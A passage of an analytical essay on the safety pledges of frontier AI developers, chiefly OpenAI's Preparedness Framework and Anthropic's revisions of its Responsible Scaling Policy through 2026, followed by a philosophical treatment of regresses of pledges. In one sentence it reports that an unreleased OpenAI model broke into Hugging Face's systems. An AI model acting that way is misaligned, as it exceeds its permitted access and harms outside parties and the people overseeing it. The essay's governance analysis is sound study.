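# Self-binding commitments among AI developers and the regress of justification

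## What AI developers have pledged and how a pledge is built

A self-binding commitment is an act by which a person or an organisation restricts now what it may or can do later. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, have published many of them since 2023. They have pledged to test their models for dangerous abilities, to hold back models they cannot make safe and, in some cases, to stop training. Most developers also keep the power to rewrite what they have published. Pledging to keep its pledges would not settle doubts about whether a developer will do so, because anyone who doubted the first pledge has the same reason to doubt the second, and any third. Philosophers call such a series a regress. The question of what could stop it concerns promising in general as much as AI.

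The developers' case for restraint starts from the risk of very large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety document, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three ways AI could cause such harm: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, aiding cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research beyond what people can oversee. Since a catastrophe would also harm people who aren't customers of the company that caused it, each developer has some reason to want all developers to be careful.

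A developer has much less reason to be careful when others are not. If it pauses alone, it loses time, customers and influence, and a less cautious developer builds the dangerous model anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first set out how policies of restraint should work in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which warned that they might slow only the cautious developers and so leave the world no safer, or even less safe.

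### Four kinds of pledge

Here, a pledge is any public statement by a developer that it will or will not do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding. The most common kind is a company's own safety framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as protocols the company was adopting "unilaterally", and emphasizes its commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models.

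On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and information sharing. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the text left open how test results would affect a decision to release a model. They also thought it unclear how much force the commitments would have without legislation.

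Some pledges are conditional on what rivals do. Under the 15 April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, but it pledges to keep its own more protective than the rival's. A bolder conditional pledge would commit a developer to match its rivals' restraint by pausing if they pause.

A structural restraint gives another body a say in what the company does. The same April 2025 document provides for a committee of OpenAI's board to oversee management's safety decisions, and the board may reverse those decisions or order a different course. Other companies could give such powers to a trust. How much this kind of arrangement restrains a company depends on who appoints the body's members and whether they would ever use their power, and neither is easy to see from outside.

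### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks share a core called the if-then commitment. The developer pledges to have stated precautions in place if a model has a stated capability, and to delay release or further training until they are in place. The idea came out of joint work in 2023 by METR (then called ARC Evals) and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky explained it for general readers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

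Karnofsky gives an example about weapons. Suppose a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If advice from a model would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

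Part of the attraction is that people who disagree about the danger can sign the same text without first persuading each other. Someone who expects such a model next year expects the precautions then, while someone who thinks it will never exist expects only to run some tests.

This form of pledge spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for updating the policy.

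### The six parts of a pledge

OpenAI's 2025 framework is detailed enough to analyze part by part, and its pledge on cyberattacks is the best example because OpenAI has since had to apply it.

The *trigger* is a level of ability that OpenAI calls Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The *required action* is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read strictly, this means the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified those measures, although elsewhere in the document OpenAI also requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

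The *judge* is whoever decides whether the trigger has been met and whether the action has been taken. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, using what the Preparedness Framework calls "holistic judgment". The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. The judge has more discretion when the standard is vague, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse.

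The *escape clause* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the rival. METR originally suggested a starker admission, in which a developer that went ahead because others had would tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

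OpenAI calls the framework a living document. Under its *amendment clause*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and sends a recommendation to the leadership through the usual process. The clause requires no outside consent and no waiting period. For the *sanction*, the framework lets employees report suspected violations and commits the company to "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report proves sound. It specifies no penalty and no outside body that could impose one.

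The trigger, the required action and the judge determine what counts as keeping the pledge, but not how hard it is to get out of. If the trigger has plainly been met and the developer no longer wants to stop, it can invoke the escape clause, amend the pledge, or break it and take the consequences. The developer's losses from these options, which include lost reputation, are *E*, *A* and *B* respectively, with *E* treated as infinite when the escape clause does not apply. A developer that wants to get out will choose the option with the smallest loss, so the pledge holds it only as firmly as min(*E*, *A*, *B*). Tightening the trigger does not change this minimum, and neither does a heavy penalty for breach if the developer can lawfully rewrite the pledge the week before.

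If a company relies on a friendly judge to find, despite clear evidence, that the trigger has not been met, that finding is a hidden breach, with the same consequences as any other breach if someone discovers it. If the evidence is unclear, the fault lies in the trigger. A friendly judge is therefore not a separate, fourth way out of a pledge. On paper, amendment is the least damaging way out of OpenAI's pledge. In practice, it may harm the company much more than the clause suggests, because a company that rewrites its rules on the day they constrain it will look to most people as if it had broken them.

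That moment came in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it pledged to pause internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it.

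The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its pledge. The new monitoring alone took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, and the company reported great cost and delay to its research. But smaller-scale training continued, which "halt further development" does not obviously allow. OpenAI could reply that it had by then specified the safeguards, which is all the pledge strictly requires. It is also hard to attribute the whole slowdown to the pledge, because OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.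 Either way, OpenAI decided when the trigger was met, what the halt covered and when it could end.

### What "commitment" can mean

Arguments about whether a developer has "broken a commitment" often depend on what "commitment" means. The word has at least four senses, and developers' documents switch between them.

A developer's "commitment" can mean a forecast, a stated intention, a promise or an enforceable duty. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI forecast that it would update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. If a forecast turns out false, the forecaster was mistaken but has wronged nobody. A stated intention is a report of what the company now plans to do. People may change their plans when circumstances change, and we criticise them only if they were insincere or changed their minds for no reason. A promise gives somebody else, the promisee, a right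 to have it kept, and the company that made it cannot cancel it just by reconsidering. An enforceable duty is one that a court or regulator can make the company perform, or punish it for neglecting.

METR's comparison of the twelve policies describes the halting conditions as commitments, but the oversight mechanisms and update procedures as intentions. Developers have thus used the weaker word for the parts that would make a pledge hard to escape.

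Some pledges have also become legal duties. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*), though most such measures worldwide were still voluntary when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed them in February. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond those requirements.

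Anthropic's policy, which the company loosened in February 2026, is a telling case of readers taking a stated intention for a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the change, defends it by saying that he had always thought of the original as a first version to improve on and that the company had always been able to revise it. Yet many readers thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He is not a neutral judge of the revision's merits, but this admission is more believable because it counts against his own side.

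### Duty, rationality and prediction

Even when everyone agrees that a developer has made a promise, three questions remain. Is the developer morally bound to keep it? Would keeping it be rational, given what the developer wants and what its rivals are doing? Will the developer keep it?

The answers can differ in any combination. A developer might owe it to the public to pause even though pausing is no longer in its interest. It might have promised nobody anything and still benefit from sticking to its announced plan, because customers and regulators have planned around it. Or it might continue a precaution that it owes to no one and would not choose today, because the staff are in place and nobody wants the embarrassment of dropping it. Karnofsky was counting on something close to this last mechanism. One of his original aims was to make companies work hard on precautions by making it embarrassing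 to fall short of their own published standard, and he argues that the commitments never had to be ironclad to do that.

People on different sides of these disputes are often answering different questions. When Karnofsky argues that slowing down alone would not have been a good idea for Anthropic, he is talking about what was wise. A critic who believes that Anthropic made a promise can agree with him and still object. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, he warns that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. That is a prediction, and it would stand even if all those commitments were morally binding. Similarly, OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is some evidence about what developers will do when a trigger is met, but almost none about what they are obliged to do.

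## Anthropic's pledge to pause, from 2023 to its revision in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer making a strong pledge, keeping the power to rewrite it, and then rewriting it. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contained the pledge to pause. People who had followed the policy for years disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word or only updated a document.

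### The first two and a half years

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set out the safeguards each level required. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank. Anthropic (2026) recalled, when announcing the rewrite, that in 2023 it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. In version 1.0, Anthropic also pledged to write the tests for each level by the time it had built a model at the level below, which kept the blank levels from becoming a loophole.

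The pledge to pause followed from this scheme and was printed in bold on the second page. As the blogger thezvi quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

Anthropic allowed itself only a narrow exception for rivals. It applied in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Williams and Freund quote the clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI.

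Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave itself more room to judge when a model needed stronger ones. It would argue case by case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous capability, instead of running tests fixed in advance. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would now lead to more testing and faster preparation, rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

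The exception for rivals changed more. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The clause had been written with a malicious developer in mind, but an ordinary competitor could now trigger it. This lowered *E*, the difficulty of invoking the escape clause, well before anyone proposed dropping the pledge.

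From the start, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, as even its critics accept. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

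Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page four lapses that it disclosed with version 2.0. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some of the tasks it used to test autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer in scale below the danger threshold that the policy called for.

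Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for a three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that understates what a model can do may never trigger the pledge. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. It lengthened the testing interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity and replaced the sixfold buffer with a looser requirement.

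Two updates in 2025 loosened the policy further. In March, Anthropic dropped its pledge to define each level's tests in advance, saying that doing so would add needless complexity, and promised instead to review its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It listed the dropped pledge in the policy's changelog but mentioned only the replacement in the summary on its website. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the biological danger came mainly from users bypassing a released model's safeguards. It activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

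### What version 3.0 removed and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It explained in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it dropped this promise because of a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on many parties and no single one can secure it. Anthropic's worry, which METR had raised in 2023, was that restraint by cautious developers alone could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

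This argument does not fully explain the rewrite. The escape clause in version 2.0 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival reached a threshold or came close, so the company could have kept its pledge and still avoided most of the danger it describes. Its announcement gives further reasons, including that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study ended.

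The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

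The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on the results. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

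Anthropic pledged to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against the most immediate danger, which is that models help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. In an appendix, it also kept some pledges to delay that depend on its competitors' position.

The company also dropped a threshold that it was finding hard to show its models had not reached. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published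 a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for such models whether or not they reached the threshold.

Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for security, alignment and other work. The company calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" but says they are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its public models and from any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must explain in each report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. An outside reviewer is required only when a report covers highly capable models and the company has removed important information from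 the public version.

### From version 3.1 to the release pause of November 2026

Anthropic made four more updates between April and July. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, added a statement that the company remained free to pause even where the policy did not require a pause. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the trust a larger role in external review, and version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

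The most telling changes concern the threshold for automated AI research, because crossing it makes external review compulsory for heavily redacted reports. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution and automation plausibly explains much of the difference.

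Three months later, Anthropic ruled out a case that this wording seems to cover. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is some evidence that this has not begun. The reason is sensible, but the change narrows the trigger. Anthropic also now guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports only to at least 200 employees, instead of sharing them with all staff who have regular clearance.

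Anthropic has, however, done much of what it said it would do under the new system. By April it had launched its planned security research projects. In October it met its goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. This was almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic both set these goals and judged whether it had met them, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

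On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong.

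It is hard to tell which of those words describes the pause. Outside the appendix on competitors, version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to. The policy may still have played some role, because Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, had relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of it. Eadicicco's report is about releases, whereas the 2023 pledge also covered training. In April, thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause became public on 30 November, too recently to tell whether it meets that condition.

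### Karnofsky's defence and what outsiders made of it

Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original pledge, bases his defence of the rewrite on what he saw while trying to carry that pledge out. He thinks the policy worked well when it set a target that was hard but achievable. For example, making models resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get round their safeguards, required help from many teams with other priorities. They helped because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it.

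The higher levels had no such effect. Readers generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could make desperate bets or improve security gradually, and they lost their earlier sense of urgency.

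Karnofsky also describes great pressure to find that a model had not crossed one of these lines, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. This is probably his best argument, though it is awkward for his own side too. If the consequences of a trigger distort a developer's judgement, the developer can remove the trigger, as version 3.0 mostly did, or let somebody else judge, and Anthropic moved much less towards outside judgement.

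Karnofsky expects that a lone pause would have looked like crying wolf, since the evidence of danger was not yet strong enough to persuade others. Because he thinks some rivals would have welcomed it as a chance to get ahead, he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off cooperating, and does not regard the race as a coordination problem. This is in tension with the official text, which cites a collective action problem as the reason. He thinks a lone pause could be right one day but has little confidence that anyone can specify the conditions in advance.

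Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and waited until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky thinks this would have left staff working on two incompatible plans. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, and thinks it would only have taught other developers that they could scrap a pledge as soon as it became inconvenient. Some people ask what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, and he replies that this revision took a year of effort.

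Outside assessments were mixed. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a pledge it would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

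They worried that other developers would copy the weakening without the new transparency, and that Anthropic was still "grading its own homework". They suggested commitments it could easily have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Chris Painter of METR also liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

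### Did Anthropic break its pledge?

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Hardly anyone argues that Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the company's sharpest critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wants people to hold the company to account for breaking a promise, so showing that the new policy is better does not answer him.

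One Anthropic employee defended the revision in a forum exchange by distinguishing between updating a policy and violating it. The employee gave examples of serious violations: going ahead without the approval of the board and the trust because rivals were just as dangerous, knowingly misleading readers of a Risk Report, or retaliating against someone who reported a breach. On this view, the policy has real content and anyone can check whether the company follows it. The power to amend was in the text from the beginning, and Anthropic used it openly. The employee also argued that following the old version would not have led to good outcomes, given how little governments had done and how few precautions some competitors were taking, and denied that cost was the problem.

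Critics reply that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it no longer wants to pause. One of them compared it to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then shares them after invoking a clause deep in its privacy policy that lets it change the terms. Few users would accept that the site had kept its word, even though the clause was always there.

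Statements by Anthropic's staff about the pledge strengthen the critics' case. According to thezvi, Habryka recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the doubter must not have read the document. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling after that level. Anthropic gave up that commitment in March 2025. Hubinger has since said that he was defending the clarity of the conditions and never claimed they would not change. His words can be read that way, but that reading does not explain the other conversations Habryka recalls.

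Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new policy but concedes much of this. He thinks much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He adds that no version made clear what a "commitment" was, and that there was no secret internal edition with footnotes about "meta-commitments" (commitments about how to treat other commitments).

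Critics also say that people acted on the pledge. A forum commenter, aysja, wrote that many had relied on it and made career decisions because of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used it to recruit staff who cared about safety, to dismiss critics and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepts that it played some part in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because he saw the voluntary pledges as a way to make similar laws more likely. One defender noted that few critics had specified who promised what, or who had changed their plans as a result. The evidence is indeed mostly testimony, much of it about private conversations.

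The employee who distinguished updating from violating had earlier named some personal red lines, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy and misleading the public about it. Another participant in the exchange used these to pose a dilemma. This participant guessed that most people took the pledge about dangerous models to mean "we won't do this", with no unspoken "unless we publicly change our mind first". If most people were wrong, the participant argued, Anthropic had let a large part of its audience be misled when it could easily have corrected them. If they were right, the pledge was unconditional and carried an implicit meta-commitment to honour it in perpetuity, which the revision broke.

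The employee has three possible replies to the argument. The first is to admit that Anthropic crossed one of the red lines. The second is to insist that the public always knew the pledge was open to revision. The text supports this second reply, but Karnofsky has accepted that the company gave the opposite impression, and Thomas's concession makes the reply even harder to defend.

The last reply is to deny that Anthropic made any implicit meta-commitment not to withdraw the promise. The charge of violation depends heavily on this point. When Karnofsky defended the rewrite, he held that Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with any high-risk system. If so, the company had withdrawn its promise without having done what it promised not to do, and the withdrawal was a breach only if the promise ruled it out. Denying the meta-commitment would not clear Anthropic of misleading people, however, because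 many believed it had made one.

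## How a pledge to keep pledges starts a regress

Suppose Anthropic had made the disputed meta-commitment explicitly, by adding a second pledge never to withdraw its pledge to pause. Critics would have had a clearer case that the revision was a breach. It is less clear that the second pledge would have bound the company more tightly, because the company would have made it on the same authority as the first and could have withdrawn it in the same way.

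The difficulty is easier to examine in an invented developer, Arden, which publishes three pledges:

- **C0:** Arden will pause training if one of its models reaches threshold X.
- **C1:** Arden will not weaken C0.
- **C2:** Arden will keep C1.

C0 forbids Arden to train past X. But Arden can still ignore C0, or it can repeal C0 on Monday and train past X on Tuesday without breaching it. The second option would breach C1, so anyone worried about amendment has reason to want C1.

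What C2 adds is less clear. If "keep" means "comply with while it is in force", any act that breaks C2 already breaks C1, so C2 forbids nothing new. If "keep" also means "leave in force", C2 forbids repealing C1, which Arden could otherwise have done before repealing C0. But Arden can still repeal C2, then C1, then C0. With *n* such pledges stacked on C0, it needs *n* + 1 repeals instead of one, and unless something makes each repeal slow or burdensome, it can announce them all at once.

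Neither reading helps with a doubt about whether Arden's pledges bind it at all. That doubt leads to a general argument:

1. A pledge binds its author only if something gives it binding force.
2. No pledge gives itself that force.
3. Nothing except another binding pledge can give it that force.
4. So behind every binding pledge there is another, and the series either never ends or returns to a pledge already in it.
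5. If every pledge in a series has only borrowed force, none of them has any.
6. So no pledge binds.

Almost everyone thinks some promises bind, and so has to reject at least one premise. Premise 3 looks the weakest, but anyone who rejects it has to explain what else could make a promise binding.

### Four regresses that are easy to confuse

At least four different questions can set off a regress of this kind, and an answer to one may leave the others untouched.

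If Arden ought to keep C0 because it promised to keep its promises, we still need a reason why it ought to keep that promise. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), found it "mysterious and incomprehensible" that a person could create a duty just by willing it and using a certain form of words. Lawyers meet the same problem with treaties. A United Nations report on treaty law holds that "no instrument can derive binding force from itself alone", so the rule that treaties bind must come from outside any treaty. States could not create that rule by treaty, because the treaty would bind them only if the rule already existed.

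Even if Arden must obey every pledge in force, it may be able to release itself from C0 by repealing it, since Arden wrote C0. This worry goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, and it is the one C1 addresses. The United Nations report discusses agreements whose obligations lapse if a party's own legislature prevents it from carrying them out. The commission's rapporteur, who wrote the report, denied that these were treaties. A state acts through its legislature as much as through its government, so such a clause would let it end its "obligation" whenever it liked, leaving at most a moral obligation or a gentleman's agreement. An ordinary promise to another person is different because the promisee holds the power of release.

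Arden might enforce its pledge by giving a trust the power to halt its training, but the trust would need a reason to use that power. A second body that could dismiss the trustees would also need a reason to act, and so would any third. Hobbes thought that words alone were too weak to restrain ambition and greed, and that people who make covenants need a common power over them that they fear. Fear of that power may explain why the parties keep their covenants, but it doesn't explain why whoever holds the power uses it. This regress is more about what Arden will do than what it ought to do.

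Arden pledges to pause once its rival Brock is bound to pause, and Brock pledges the same about Arden, so each pledge depends on the other. Even if both developers accept that promises bind, neither wants to repeal anything, and a perfect enforcer stands ready, each is still waiting for the other. The philosopher Graham Priest, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, imagined an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if its neighbour makes it so. Either all the objects are active or all are passive, and nothing in the row determines which. Two developers form a loop instead of an endless row, but there are still two consistent outcomes, since either both are bound to pause or neither is. It takes further argument to show whether better wording could select one of them.

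### When a regress does harm

A series of grounds can go on for ever, return to where it began, or stop. Any of these can be harmless.

Each natural number has a successor, so the series never ends, but few people consider this a problem. Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, gives truth as another example. If it is true that Arden published C0, then it is true that this is true, and so on without limit. The first statement can be true even though the series never ends, because each later statement depends on the ones before it. Maurin argues that a regress does harm when the dependence runs the other way, so that the first item depends on the second, the second on the third, and none can hold until a last one does.

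The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the harmful kind of regress with a bag of sugar. Anne has none, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain is finite, Anne's sugar came from the person at the end, who is now a bag short. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag even though nobody has lost one.

Both kinds of series can start from C0. If C0 binds Arden independently of any further pledge, it is true that Arden is bound, true that this is true, and so on, but this endless series is harmless. If C0 binds Arden only because C1 does, and C1 only because C2 does, and so on, Arden is in the same position as Anne.

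Philosophers disagree about whether the direction of dependence explains every bad regress. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses go wrong for several reasons, and that some are objectionable only because they multiply entities without enough benefit. The trouble with the regress of pledges is that each pledge relies on the next for its credibility, which would be a problem even in a series of three. A company could cover infinitely many pledges in one sentence ("Arden will keep every pledge in this series, however long"), but anyone who doubted C0 would doubt that sentence too.

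Premise 5 has serious opponents, however. Priest and Ricki Bliss, another philosopher, argue that each member of an endless chain can really have the property in question and owe it to the next member. This leaves unexplained why the chain as a whole has the property when it might not have had it. Their argument may well be right about chains of existence, which they were discussing, but it is little help to somebody deciding whether to rely on Arden. That person wants to know whether the pledges all bind or are all empty, which is the question the argument leaves open.

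Peter Klein's work on reasons for belief suggests another way out. Klein holds that one proposition can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other sufficiently probable. The first must itself be justified, but that is not why it supports the second, so no justification has to be passed down the chain. C1 might help C0 in a similar way. Publishing it could make a later retreat from C0 more embarrassing, whether or not C1 was morally binding. But then Arden would be held to its pledge by embarrassment, which is not itself a pledge. Anyone who takes this way out gives up premise 3, at least for the kind of force that embarrassment can supply.

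Circles are harder to judge. If C0 binds only because C1 does, and C1 only because C0 does, the pledges are like Anne and Breanna each offering to lend the other sugar when neither has any. Some circles are harmless because they merely describe a relation. A dollar is worth so many pounds and a pound so many dollars, but neither fact gives either currency its value. More ambitiously, the epistemologist Laurence BonJour held that a whole system of beliefs is justified by its coherence, and each belief by belonging to the system, so no single belief has to pass justification to the next. A defender of circular pledges would need a similar account, in which some feature of the whole arrangement makes the pledges binding.

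A well-known objection to theories that base the duty to keep a promise on trust is that they are circular. On these theories, a promise binds because the promisee has come to trust the promisor, but the obvious reason to trust someone who has promised is that the promise binds them. Neither the trust nor the duty can arise unless there is some other reason for the trust or the two can arise together.

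Aristotle thought desire must have a stopping point. If we wanted everything only for the sake of something else, he argued, all our desire would be "futile and vain", so there must be something we want for its own sake. Stopping at an arbitrary point does harm. If Arden announces that C2 needs no support, a critic can ask why C0, the only pledge anyone cared about, ever needed any. A good stopping point has to differ from the pledges above it in a way that explains why the same question does not arise again.

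### Carroll's Tortoise

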